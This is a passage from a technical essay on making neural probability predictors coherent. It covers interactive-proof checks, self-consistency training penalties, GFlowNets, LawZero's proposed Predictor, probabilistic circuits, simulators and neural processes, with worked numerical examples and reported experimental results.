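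An interactive proof could provide outside help. In such a proof, a fast checker puts randomly chosen questions to a powerful prover who may be lying, and the checker must be much more likely to accept a true claim than a false one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which applies the idea to people questioning language models, requires the gap between these probabilities not to shrink too quickly as problems grow. Random coherence tests fail this requirement in the worst case, because a network with a contradiction in only one of 10^30 places would almost certainly pass.

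The theorem IP = PSPACE guarantees that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time checker. This includes checking coherence, even when some probabilities are zero. But the theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no developer has.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes doubly-efficient proofs, in which an honest prover also needs only polynomial time. In the construction it describes, the checker's work depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of successive steps in the computation, while the prover's work grows with the size of the whole computation. A computation that tests every four-point condition has size exponential in the number of bits, so the prover could not finish quickly even though the checker could.

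### The answers in one proof

A single proof uses a finite list of answers, and contradictions elsewhere in the network don't affect it. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) gives an example of an incoherent list: A has probability 0.5 given B, B has probability 0.5, and A has probability 0.1. The first two answers give A and B together a probability of 0.25, which is more than the 0.1 given to A alone. The linear program for this list has only four unknowns, one for each combination of truth values of A and B, and software would immediately find that it has no solution.

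The computation needed to check coherence depends more on the number of statements than on the number of answers. Ten statements give about a thousand unknowns, and 20 give about a million. The general problem is NP-complete, so long lists can be hard to check.

But proofs often have a structure that makes the check much smaller. Suppose a proof has 20 statements in a fixed order, and each answer involves only statements from some group of three consecutive ones. We can then give each of the 18 groups its own table of eight probabilities, and require neighbouring tables to agree on the joint probabilities of the two statements they share. Tables that agree in this way always combine into one joint distribution, so the linear program needs only 144 unknowns instead of about a million.

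A coherent list also has a short certificate. If any joint distribution fits m answers, then some distribution that gives positive probability to at most 2m + 1 combinations also fits them. This bound follows from a standard fact about linear programs, and it holds even when every condition must have positive probability. If a proof uses 200 answers, the developer could show that they are coherent by publishing at most 401 combinations and their probabilities. A reviewer would only have to add up the relevant probabilities and compare the results with the network's answers, though finding the combinations may take the developer much longer.

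Running any of these checks on statements in ordinary language first requires working out which combinations are logically possible. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether claims can be true together. Comparing every pair among 100 claims takes 4,950 calls to the model, and more if its judgements are unreliable enough to need repeating. The paper's method, QXR, looks for small sets of conflicting claims. The number of calls in each round grows with the size of the largest such set times the logarithm of the number of claims. If no conflict involves more than three of 100 claims, that is on the order of 20 calls per round. A wrong judgement could still make the linear program exclude a possible combination or include an impossible one.

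## Training losses that penalise contradictions

Checks can miss contradictions, so developers may want to train networks to produce fewer of them. Log loss scores each answer separately. A self-consistency loss adds a penalty computed from several answers at once. The penalty is zero when the answers satisfy a chosen probability identity. It doesn't depend on what happened, so developers can apply it to queries without recorded outcomes.

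### Bayes' rule as a penalty

The best-studied version is for neural posterior estimators, which infer a simulator's parameters θ from the data Y that it produces. The scientists who train them have a prior p(θ) and a likelihood p(Y|θ), which is the probability of the data given the parameters. The network returns q(θ|Y), an estimate of the posterior p(θ|Y). Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

p(Y) = p(θ) × p(Y|θ) / p(θ|Y).

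The left side is the marginal likelihood, the overall probability of the data. It doesn't contain θ, so the right side must have the same value for every θ. If the value changes with θ when we replace the true posterior with the network's estimate, the estimate is wrong.

Suppose a valve is equally likely to be stuck or free. An alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if the valve is stuck and 0.2 if it is free. After the alarm sounds, the network assigns a posterior probability of 0.6 to "stuck" and 0.4 to "free".

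| | Prior × likelihood | Network's posterior | Implied probability of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Free | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The two implied values for the probability of an alarm differ, which is enough to show an error without knowing the true value of 0.5. Their logarithms are −0.41 and −1.39, which have a variance of 0.24. With the correct posterior of 0.8 and 0.2, both implied values are 0.5 and the variance is zero.

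Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*, introduced this variance as a training penalty. The full loss is

log loss + λ × Var[ ln p(θ) + ln p(Y|θ) − ln q(θ|Y) ],

where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

If the prior and the likelihood are known, only the true posterior makes the penalty zero. A variance of zero means that p(θ) p(Y|θ) / q(θ|Y) equals some constant A for every θ, so q(θ|Y) = p(θ) p(Y|θ) / A. The network's probabilities sum to 1, so A must equal p(Y), which makes q the posterior given by Bayes' rule. For small errors, the penalty also measures nearly the same thing as log loss. If we weight the parameter values by their true posterior probabilities, half the variance is close to the KL divergence between the true posterior and the network's. In the valve example, half the variance is 0.077 and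 the KL divergence is 0.092.

When θ can take many values, trying them all is impossible. Schmitt and colleagues drew a few values from the network's current posterior, because they expected the largest deviations where that posterior is high. The posterior is very poor early in training, so they kept λ at zero for the first part of each run.

### Experiments with simulated data

Schmitt and colleagues compared networks of the same design trained with and without the penalty. Their main measure was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero when they match.

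In one task, the network had to locate a hidden signal source from 30 noisy measurements. With 1,024 training simulations, a penalty using ten parameter values per example lowered the average MMD from 0.39 to 0.27. Using more values didn't generally help. But in a task with 160-dimensional data, the MMD fell from 0.88 without the penalty to 0.78 with five values and 0.54 with 100.

Another task, a standard benchmark called two moons, has a posterior shaped like two crescents. Training with the penalty on 512 simulations gave about the same accuracy as training without it on 4,096. The penalty also made each network's estimates of ln p(Y) for a single dataset much more consistent. With 4,096 simulations, their 95% range was 1.14 wide on average, compared with 10.21 without the penalty. The narrower range is weaker evidence of accuracy, because it measures almost the same thing that the penalty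 trains the network to reduce.

The penalty helps because it extracts more information from each simulation. A simulation pairs its data with only one parameter value, but the likelihood formula gives how probable the same data would be under any other value.

### Data from outside the training range

Scientists can compute the penalty on real data, as Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*. Log loss requires the true parameter values, which real data don't include.

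The simplest test had ten unknown parameters, each with a prior centred at 0 and with a standard deviation of 1. The network was trained on 1,024 simulations, and the penalty was applied to 32 unlabelled observations centred at 3. Without the penalty, the network produced wrong posteriors with almost no width for observations centred at 2 or more. With the penalty, it stayed accurate well beyond 3. Even four unlabelled observations brought a clear improvement, but they had to lie at least somewhat outside the range of the simulations.

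Mishra and colleagues then modelled air passenger traffic from 15 European countries to the United States. They measured how far the network's posteriors were from those computed by Stan, a slower and more reliable program. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance over all 15 countries, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

| Parameter | No penalty | Penalty on 4 countries | Penalty on 8 countries | Penalty on all 15 |
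|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| Effect of last year's change | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| Effect of household debt | 0.154 | 0.112 | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| Effect of GDP | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.013 |
| Noise level | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.170 | 0.011 |

The impressive results in the last column are for a training penalty that covered the same countries as the test. When the penalty covered only four of those countries, the estimates of the noise level barely improved.

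The choice of data for the penalty can matter more than whether a penalty is used. In a further comparison with 40,960 training simulations, Mishra and colleagues applied the penalty to simulated data, as Schmitt and colleagues had done. This made the distance greater than with no penalty for four of the five parameters, and for the noise level it doubled from 0.227 to 0.459. With the penalty on real data from all 15 countries, the distance for the noise level was 0.016.

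The penalty moves the network towards the posterior that follows from the assumed prior and likelihood, so it can't correct a prior or likelihood that misdescribes air traffic.

### When the likelihood is learned too

The valve example supplied the figures 0.8 and 0.2 from outside the network, so the network can satisfy the identity only by learning the correct posterior. Many simulators have no likelihood formula, so scientists must train a second network to estimate the likelihood. The two networks can then satisfy the identity while both are wrong.

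Suppose the second network estimates that the alarm sounds with probability 0.6 if the valve is stuck and 0.4 if it is free. The first network still gives posterior probabilities of 0.6 for stuck and 0.4 for free. The implied probability of an alarm is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 0.5 for the stuck valve and 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 0.5 for the free one. These values agree, so the penalty is zero even though both networks are wrong.

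Mishra and colleagues point out an extreme case in which the posterior always equals the prior and the likelihood is the same for every parameter value. These networks satisfy Bayes' rule perfectly but have learned nothing from the data, much like a network that always answers 0.5. Log loss has to prevent this collapse. For example, the alarm sounds in 80% of simulations with a stuck valve, so an estimate of 0.6 raises the average log loss on those simulations by 0.09.

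In practice, the penalty still helped when scientists combined it with log loss. Both the two-moons task and the 160-dimensional one used a learned likelihood. Schmitt and colleagues also tried a likelihood network that was deliberately too simple for a model of gene expression, and found no substantial loss of accuracy in the posterior. But the benefits were smaller than with a known likelihood. In the ten-parameter test by Mishra and colleagues, learning the likelihood led to larger errors, especially in the width of the posterior.

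The same distinction matters when a network is used to find which of several models best explains the data. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (Kucharský, Mishra and Habermann, 2025) tested several ways of doing this on two artificial and two real problems. Consistency training made the results more robust when the likelihood was available, even if the models fitted the data badly. Methods that estimated each model's parameters and then computed its marginal likelihood from them consistently did better than networks that estimated the models' probabilities or marginal likelihoods directly. Any verifier that takes a theory's posterior probability directly from a network may have the same weakness.

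### Penalties on marginals and conditionals

A Bayes penalty covers one kind of query, the parameters given the data. For networks that answer queries about any set of variables, we can penalise violations of the chain rule. Generative marginalization models, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, do this with two sets of estimates. One gives the marginal probability of any partial combination of values, and the other gives the probability of one more variable given that combination. da Silva, Mesquita and Lahlou (2026), in *Particle GFlowNets*, describe the condition that links them:

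p(known values) × p(new value | known values) = p(known values and new value).

Training picks a random order of the variables and a random position in that order, then penalises the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. In the train example, the network's answers put the probability of rain and a late train together at 0.18 starting from rain, but at 0.165 starting from a late train. If its direct answer for the pair is 0.18, the penalty is zero for the first order and (ln 0.165 − ln 0.18)² ≈ 0.008 for the second.

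If the condition holds everywhere, all the answers are coherent. The conditional probabilities of the new variable's values sum to 1, so summing the condition over those values shows that each marginal is the sum of the marginals that add that variable to it. Repeating this step for the remaining variables shows that every marginal is a sum of cells in one full joint probability table.

Any joint distribution satisfies the condition, so satisfying it doesn't make that table the right one. These models therefore also need a target. In the version da Silva and colleagues discuss, the target is a known function R(x), which gives every full combination x a weight proportional to its probability. Like a known likelihood, R(x) supplies outside information.

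Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, start from the same kind of target. They build an object in steps and aim to produce each finished object x with a probability proportional to R(x). To picture this, imagine water flowing from an empty object through partly built ones to the finished ones. Let F(s) be the flow through a partial object s. The detailed balance condition is

F(s) × P(next step leads to s′ | s) = F(s′) × P(previous object was s | s′).

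The partial objects can be combinations of known values, filled in one variable at a time in a fixed order. Each combination then has only one possible predecessor, so the last factor is 1. Da Silva and colleagues prove that, in this case, F(s) divided by the total flow is the marginal probability of s. Detailed balance then becomes the chain-rule condition above, and they conclude that generative marginalization models are a special kind of GFlowNet.

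Δ-AI (delta amortized inference), which Falet and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses even smaller constraints. It works for graphical models in which each variable links directly to only a few others. Suppose that in a long chain of binary variables, as in the earlier belief propagation example, each variable equal to 1 multiplies a combination's weight by 1.5, and each pair of equal neighbours multiplies it by 3. If a variable B has neighbours A and C that are both 1, changing B from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 1.5 × 3 × 3 = 13.5, whatever the values in the rest of the chain.

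The network draws the variables from left to right, each given the one before. Changing B therefore affects only two factors, the probability of B given A and the probability of C given B. Suppose the network gives 0.9 for B=1 given A=1, 0.9 for C=1 given B=1, and 0.5 for C=1 given B=0. Changing B from 0 to 1 then multiplies the combination's probability by (0.9/0.1) × (0.9/0.5) = 16.2, which is higher than the target ratio of 13.5. The loss is the squared difference between ln 16.2 and ln 13.5, or about 0.03. Each training step needs values for only three variables, even if the chain has thousands. If every such constraint holds, the network's distribution equals the target, because changing one variable at a time can turn any combination into any other, so the constraints fix the ratio between any two combinations' probabilities.

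Small local constraints don't make learning a hard distribution easy. *Universality and Convergence of Generative Flows* (2026) proves that a GFlowNet's loss bounds its sampling error, but also that training speed depends on how long a related random walk takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. If that takes very long, removing the contradictions may too. Guarantees can also require more than a low average loss. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) mentions a bound on the total variation error that assumes that a single bound holds for every residual.

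### The training objective for the Scientist AI

In their paper on LawZero's Predictor, Bengio and colleagues require the training objective to act as a divergence from the posterior P_n. They describe the training as "driven by the removal of epistemic inconsistencies" and cite Richardson's work on measuring inconsistency with dependency graphs.

*Local Inconsistency Resolution* (2026) describes a training procedure that reduces the inconsistency of such a graph. The procedure focuses on some parts of the graph and adjusts only the parameters it controls. Training a GFlowNet is a special case, except that the loss weights paths differently. This reweighting keeps the same minimum but can change the course of training.

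Bengio and colleagues also require the training objective and updates to depend only on the fixed dataset and the prior. Developers therefore can't reward a Predictor for what happens after its deployment, or use those outcomes to choose among saved versions.

The training objective is meant to penalise contradictions in the Predictor's explanations too. If the data record that someone made a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations. Bengio and colleagues argue that a plausible-sounding explanation that doesn't support its conclusion must break the laws of probability somewhere, and that the objective would penalise it.

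Suppose a reviewer reports that a program is malicious. Before the report, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.1 that the program is malicious. It gives the report a probability of 0.9 if the program is malicious and 0.05 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the program is malicious should rise to about 0.67 after the report, but the Predictor answers 0.3. The implied probability of the report is then 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 0.3 when calculated from the malicious case and 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.7 ≈ 0.06 when calculated from the non-malicious case. The loss penalises the Predictor because these two values differ.

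Training could remove the penalty by raising the answer from 0.3 to 0.67, or by leaving the answer at 0.3 and raising the probability of a false report from 0.05 to 0.23. All four numbers come from the Predictor, so this resembles the case of a learned likelihood. If the dataset contains many programs that turned out to be harmless, along with what reviewers wrote about them, log loss will keep the false-report probability near its correct value. If such records are scarce, training could remove the contradiction that would have revealed the underestimate of harm without correcting the underestimate itself.

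No one has trained the Predictor yet, so there are no measurements of how well this objective works. Bengio and colleagues plan to train it from scratch, but suggest that researchers could look for early evidence of the objective's advantages by fine-tuning an existing language model on it.

### Rare queries

A self-consistency loss could be most valuable for rare queries, because developers can choose how often to apply it to them. In the earlier example of a rare emergency, answering 0.01 instead of 0.5 for the probability of harm added only 0.00016 to the average log loss. If the prior and the likelihood are known, this error of 4.6 in the log-odds gives a variance of 5.3 over the two outcomes. If 1% of the penalty checks concern this emergency and λ is 1, the error adds 0.053 to the average loss, over 300 times as much as it added to the log loss.

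This depends on which parameter values the check uses. If it draws them from the network's own posterior, as in the experiments above, each draw has only a 1% chance of being "harm", so ten draws include no "harm" 90% of the time. All ten then give the same implied probability of the data, and the penalty is zero. A developer can evaluate both outcomes when there are only two, but evaluating thousands isn't practical, and the penalty may miss the one to which the network wrongly gives a negligible probability. Log loss avoids this problem when outcomes are available, because it penalises the network whenever the neglected outcome occurs.

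### Identities that training never checks

Training can check only a small share of the identities. For 30 binary variables, the chain-rule condition consists of about four quadrillion equations. A training run that checked a trillion of them would cover about 0.02%, so the network must satisfy the rest by generalising.

A penalty can also miss contradictions that its identities don't cover. The earlier network's answers about three variables were coherent within every pair but not overall. A penalty that compared answers only within pairs would be zero for that network, so more training on it would not change the answers. A separate test is therefore still needed when the penalty is low, and it should use identities that the developer didn't train on.

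Consistency training on some queries can also worsen the answers to others. In *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026) trained networks on simulations, then trained them further using only the penalty, on one real dataset after another. In a linear regression problem with ten datasets, the network lost much of its accuracy on the earlier ones, and by the end it was less accurate than a network without consistency training. The network for the air traffic data, where each country was a separate dataset, also lost accuracy on earlier datasets.

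Keeping some old data in the training set largely prevented forgetting. In the regression problem, 100 observations from each earlier dataset were enough. An alternative that limits how much the weights most important for earlier datasets can change worked less well, and was only slightly better than no consistency training. There was no clear forgetting in a third experiment, on people's response times, but its datasets were similar, with average response times of 0.4 to 0.7 seconds and accuracy of 90% to 95%. A predictor meant to answer questions about any subject would face far more varied queries.

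### Cost and stability

The penalty slows training but does not affect the speed of later answers. Each example requires a probability for every parameter value drawn, which takes little compute for networks that can calculate these probabilities directly. Diffusion models and similar designs require numerical integration for each probability, so Mishra and colleagues consider them less practical for this purpose. For a predictor that answers questions about statements, comparing a direct answer with one calculated from two cases takes four queries, while log loss takes one.

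If the likelihood is known, the penalty alone would be enough in theory, because only the true posterior makes it zero. But when Mishra and colleagues trained networks on the penalty alone, it often took extreme values at the start and training failed to progress. They recommend combining it with log loss and, for difficult problems, raising λ gradually from zero.

### Whether consistency training improves accuracy

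These experiments compare networks that differ mainly in whether training included the penalty, so they are better evidence than the correlation between consistency and accuracy in existing language models. The penalty often made posteriors much more accurate when the likelihood was known and the data were well chosen. The gains were smaller when the likelihood was learned, and accuracy sometimes fell when the data were badly chosen.

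However, the experiments used statistical models with fixed sets of parameters and measured the accuracy of whole posteriors. They didn't test whether the penalty corrects errors in very small probabilities, which a harm bound depends on. They also didn't involve natural-language statements, for which nobody can write down the likelihood.

Mishra and colleagues argue that there is no trade-off between log loss and the penalty when the likelihood is known, because the true posterior minimises both. This holds for a network that can represent the true posterior, but a smaller network may have to choose between reducing log loss and reducing the penalty. For example, the earlier network was too small to take the weather into account when predicting the train, so its answer about the train contradicted its correct answers about rain. Since it can't improve its answer about the train, it can become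 coherent only by ignoring the train when predicting the weather and always answering 0.40 for rain. Its average log loss on the questions about rain would then rise from 0.638 to 0.673. A strong enough penalty would push this network towards these coherent but less accurate answers.

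## Models that are coherent by construction

Training penalties make contradictions rarer, but if a model stores one joint distribution and computes every answer from it exactly, its answers can't contradict each other, even before training. However, computing those answers can be very hard, even when the distribution takes little space to store.

### Answers out of order

A GPT-style model stores its joint distribution as conditional probabilities in a fixed order. We can see how much computation other queries take by adding a third variable, M, to the train example, where M is 1 if a commuter misses a meeting. The model stores a probability of 0.40 for rain, then 0.45 for a late train on rainy mornings and 0.20 on dry ones. For a missed meeting, it stores 0.80 (rain, late train), 0.10 (rain, on time), 0.60 (dry, late) and 0.05 (dry, on time).

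The chance of a missed meeting given the weather and the train is a simple lookup. But suppose we know only that the commuter missed the meeting and want the probability that it rained. We have to add up every case the model would have gone through on the way:

- Rain: 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.166.
- Dry: 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.096.

The answer is 0.166/(0.166 + 0.096), or about 0.63. With three variables, this calculation requires adding four products. Computing the probability of the first of 30 binary variables given the last requires adding 537 million products, and with 100 variables it requires adding about 6 × 10^29.

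A developer could order the variables to suit a guardrail, with the evidence first and the harm immediately after it. The network would then directly output the probability of harm given the evidence, which is what the guardrail usually needs. If one piece of evidence is missing, however, the model has to sum over its possible values. Training a second network with a different order would avoid the sum but bring back contradictions, because the two networks may not agree on a single joint distribution.

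The sum is much easier if each variable depends on only a few others. Suppose the meeting depends only on the train, with a 0.70 chance of missing it if the train is late and 0.07 otherwise. Summing out the weather first gives a 0.30 chance of a late train, so the chance of a missed meeting is 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.07 = 0.259. In a chain of 30 such variables, each of the 29 steps takes four multiplications. But when many variables are linked to many others, every order of summing produces a large intermediate table.

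*Delta-AI* (Falet, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used a factorisation of this kind for its sampler. If the links in the target formed long loops, the method first had to add more links, making some variables depend on more of the others. The paper also trained one sampler to work in several orders so that it could answer questions about different subsets of variables. As in other any-order networks, different orders can give conflicting probabilities.

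### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit is an arithmetic circuit with restrictions on what it may add and multiply. The restrictions make it possible to sum out any set of variables in one pass. A small circuit for the original train table is

P(R, L) = 0.40 × [R=1] × f(L) + 0.60 × [R=0] × g(L).

Here [R=1] is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise, and [R=0] is the reverse. The function f gives 0.45 to a late train and 0.55 to one on time, while g gives 0.20 and 0.80. To leave a variable out of a query, we replace each piece that mentions it with 1, which is the piece's total over the variable's values. The probability of a late train is then 0.40 × 1 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 1 × 0.20 = 0.30. To find the probability of rain given a late train, we also evaluate the circuit with R=1 and L=1, which gives 0.18, and divide by 0.30 to get 0.60. Every conditional query takes two passes like these, however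 many variables are unknown.

This shortcut depends on two conditions:

- Decomposability: the parts that a circuit multiplies together must have no variables in common. The total of a product is then the product of the totals. If we multiplied f(L) by g(L), each would have a total of 1, but the total of their product would be 0.45 × 0.20 + 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.53.
- Smoothness: the parts that a circuit adds together must involve the same variables. If the rain term left out f(L), a correct sum over L would count that term twice, once for each value of L, but the shortcut would count it once.

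This structure limits the circuit's flexibility. Each product treats its parts as independent, so the circuit can express dependence only by adding up different products. Suppose 30 binary variables form 15 independent pairs, and the two members of each pair are fair coins that always match. A circuit that keeps the pairs together needs only two products per pair. But a circuit whose top level separates the two members of every pair needs 32,768 products there, one for every setting of the 15 coins. When many variables depend on one another, every split may separate some that are strongly linked.

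Emerson suggests these circuits for people willing to give up flexibility. His hardness results rely on circuits that can simulate any logical formula, which these restricted circuits cannot do.

The shortcut works for events that fix the values of individual variables, but a safety specification may define harm by a long logical formula, whose probability can be hard to compute even when the circuit is a single product of independent fair coins. The probability that a formula about the coins is true is the share of outcomes that satisfy it, and nobody knows a fast way to count those outcomes for every formula. A verifier would therefore want the harm to be one of the circuit's variables.

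### Sampling from a simulator

A developer can also write the world model as a simulator, a program that makes random draws and produces one possible course of events per run. The program defines a single joint distribution over everything it records, which can have almost any form. Summing over all possible runs is usually infeasible, so people estimate probabilities by running the program many times and counting how often each outcome occurs.

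Even a coherent simulator can give incoherent estimates if we use new runs for each question. Suppose the simulator reproduces the train table exactly, and we use 1,000 runs per question. One batch gives 0.312 for a late train. Three more batches give 0.39 for rain, 0.44 for a late train given rain and 0.19 for a late train on a dry morning, which together imply about 0.288 for a late train.

Using the same runs for every question removes the conflict. Suppose 1,000 shared runs come out like this:

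| | Late | On time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 185 | 212 | 397 |
| Dry | 117 | 486 | 603 |
| Total | 302 | 698 | 1,000 |

Every answer is now a ratio of counts from one table, so all the answers fit the joint distribution in which each cell's probability is its share of the runs. The answers still contain sampling error, but it all comes from the same runs.

Sampling also gives a verifier a known margin of error, which an amortized predictor does not. By Hoeffding's inequality, 45,000 independent runs are enough to have 95% confidence that the estimates for 200 events are all within 0.01 of the simulator's probabilities. The verifier must choose the events before it sees the runs. These margins do not measure how accurately the simulator describes the real world.

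Rare events are the main weakness. If a harm has a probability of one in 100,000, a batch of 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate from the shared table will be zero, which is coherent but wrong. As with random coherence tests, rarer events require more runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of a harm is at most one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a single harm. Conditional queries can be worse, because they can use only the runs in which the evidence occurs, which may be one in 10,000.

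Latent-variable models work similarly. They draw a hidden variable from a fixed prior and then draw each visible quantity given the hidden one. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) outlines a proof that such a model is consistent. All queries use the same prior, so leaving a quantity out of a query removes only that quantity's factor. Averaging over the hidden variable may again require sampling, in which case the answers agree exactly only if they use the same samples.

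### Averaging over explanations

LawZero's Predictor also averages over hidden variables when it uses the Explainer's intermediate statements. The Explainer can add an order for the statements or a graph of their dependencies. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation and "not an independent source of truth", because the statements' truth values come from the Predictor's own probabilities.

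This should improve coherence, because a question may be easier to answer once an explanation is given, just as a proof sketch can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a first impression does. When the errors in the answers are smaller, the answers can't contradict each other as much.

Averaging can also cancel contradictions. Suppose that, given B, the Predictor assigns 0.85 to A and 0.25 to not A, which sum to 1.10. Given not B, it assigns 0.30 and 0.60, which sum to 0.90. If B has a probability of 0.5, the averages are 0.575 and 0.425, which sum to 1. The amount by which the averaged sum differs from 1 is the weighted average of the differences in the separate cases, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. If the answers are coherent within every case, their averages are coherent too, because a weighted average of joint distributions is a joint distribution.

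These arguments assume that the queries use the same statements and weights. The sandbox example showed how far apart the answers can be when the statements differ. Drawing truth values separately for each query also adds noise, as separate simulator runs do.

Using the same statement everywhere still wouldn't guarantee coherence, because evidence changes the weights in the average. Suppose the Explainer always proposes B, and the Predictor gives B a probability of 0.5. It gives some evidence E a probability of 0.6 if B is true and 0.2 if it isn't, so the average for E is 0.40. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B given E should be 0.75. But the Predictor estimates that probability in a separate forward pass, which might return 0.60. If it gives A a probability of 0.8 given B and E, and 0.4 given E without B, the Explainer's average for A given E is 0.64. A verifier that uses the 0.75 from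 Bayes' rule instead gets 0.70.

The formal definition allows this, because it requires only the training target, and not the Predictor itself, to be a joint distribution.

Designers could make the Explainer coherent by fixing one list of statements in one order. They would use the Predictor as a simulator to draw complete sets of truth values once, then answer every query by counting within those sets. But the Explainer could no longer pick the most relevant statements for each question, and rare evidence might match none of the stored sets.

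### Four properties that are hard to combine

Researchers who build neural processes have studied this conflict most closely. A neural process is a network that takes a set of observations, called the context, and predicts values at any points the user chooses, such as tomorrow's temperature in places without a weather station. *Autoregressive Conditional Neural Processes* (Bruinsma, Markou and colleagues, 2023) compares four classes of these networks.

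| Class | Consistent | Models dependence | Non-Gaussian | Exact training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gaussian | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Latent-variable | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Autoregressive | no | yes | yes | yes |

"Consistent" means a prediction doesn't depend on the order of the points or on which other points the user asks about. "Non-Gaussian" means the predictions don't have to be bell curves, and "exact training" means the network can compute its log loss without approximation.

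A conditional neural process is consistent only because it treats all its predictions as independent, which can be dangerous when several things go wrong together. Bruinsma and colleagues mention the risk of low wind at an offshore wind farm coinciding with heavy cloud over a solar farm. If each has a 10% probability, independence puts the chance of both at 1%, but the true figure could be as high as 10%. A harm bound based on the network's answers could therefore be ten times too low, even though those answers are coherent.

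Bruinsma and colleagues changed only how trained networks of this class make predictions. They had the network predict one point, drew a value from that prediction, added it to the context as if it had been observed, and moved on to the next point. On artificial sawtooth curves, this raised the average log-likelihood per point from 2.38 to 3.60 (higher is better), compared with 3.51 for the best latent-variable network. On simulated cloud cover over Antarctica, it rose from 1.03 to 1.27. The average error in predicted cloud cover didn't change, so the improvement came from how predictions at different points depended on each other.

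The predictions now depend on the order and spacing of the points, and each point requires its own forward pass. *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024) confirms that predictions made this way no longer define a stochastic process, which is a single joint distribution covering every possible point. Users can instead predict points in blocks and treat the points within each block as independent, which is faster and less inconsistent but captures less of the dependence between points.

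Bruinsma and colleagues knew of no model class with all four properties. Klötergens, Hanika and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Multivariate Time Series*, claim to combine them. In their model, one network predicts each value separately. A second supplies a copula, a function that describes only how the values depend on each other. It builds the copula from a mixture of multivariate bell curves, so the dependence can take complicated forms.

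The model stays consistent because its mixture weights depend only on the context, the mean and spread for a point depend only on that point and the context, and the correlation between two points depends only on those two points and the context. Removing a point from the query therefore removes its mean, spread and correlations and leaves the other parameters unchanged.

In tests on one climate dataset and three hospital datasets, the model predicted better than every network that learned the single-value predictions and their dependence together. It roughly matched TACTiS-2, a flexible copula model without the consistency guarantee, which the researchers adapted to the same data. They also checked whether adding each copula changed the single-value predictions. As a control, they drew two sets of 1,000 samples from the same single-value model, so any difference between the sets was sampling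 error. Adding the TACTiS-2 copula changed the predictions by 5 to 40 times the control difference, while the change from the new model's copula was equal or close to the control difference.

To guarantee coherence, the model must keep the structure of its correlations fairly simple, and its mixture weights can't adapt to the points in the query. Klötergens and colleagues argue that neither restriction matters much in practice. But their model predicts numerical measurements, which are much easier to organise this way than statements in natural language.

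### Consistent only within one context

More importantly for a verifier, the guarantee holds for only one context at a time. Suppose we ask for the joint distribution of tomorrow's temperature and snowfall, and then learn the snowfall. To get the new temperature distribution, we can condition the joint distribution on the snowfall, or add the snowfall to the context and run the network again. The design doesn't guarantee that the two results will agree.

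Young (2026), in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes*, studies this second kind of consistency. Conditional neural processes violate it. Their joint distribution treats all values as independent, so learning one value should leave the predictions for the others unchanged, but adding it to the context changes them. Young measures the change by the KL divergence between the new prediction and the old one.

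These networks convert each observation into a vector and average the vectors, so adding one observation to n earlier ones moves the average by at most an amount proportional to 1/(n+1). The divergence grows with the square of how far the average moves. In Young's simplest case, with all the constants set to 1, the divergence is at most 2/(n+1)². This bound is 0.056 with five observations and 0.0002 with 100. Young concludes that the inconsistency is worst below about ten observations and negligible above 50.

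A shrinking gap doesn't show that the network is updating correctly, because a coherent learner's predictions also move less as data accumulate. Young points out that a network with no gap would ignore new evidence entirely. Small steps can also add up. In the worst case that Young constructs, adding one surprising observation to 100 others gives a divergence of 0.0002, but adding 100 surprising observations gives 0.5.

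A verifier can avoid the problem by getting one joint distribution at the start and computing every conditional probability from it. Its proof will then be coherent, but it may conflict with a proof that starts from a different context.

### Whether to accept incoherence

The best choice in Emerson's trade-off between speed, flexibility and coherence depends on the use. He suggests accepting slow inference to keep flexibility and coherence when a model's structure is well understood, as with physical laws. Probabilistic circuits are coherent and fast, while ordinary amortized predictors are flexible and fast.

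He also argues for accepting the contradictions. Most users want predictions given what they have observed, so they need conditional probabilities and may never need the joint distribution. Requiring a compact joint distribution would also make models less flexible, as his complexity results imply. The results of Bruinsma and colleagues support this view, since their predictions became much better when they gave up consistency. Newer flexible designs often give up consistency too. *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* (2026), which combines a language model with a neural process, describes its model as unlikely to be consistent.

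Others consider a joint distribution essential. Hassan, Loka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models*, note that neural processes and networks like TabPFN are very good at single predictions, but many applications need joint ones. Klötergens and colleagues argue that it would be hard to trust a weather model whose temperature forecast depends on whether someone also asked about snow. Young recommends consistent designs for some kinds of sequential decisions, unless the context is large.

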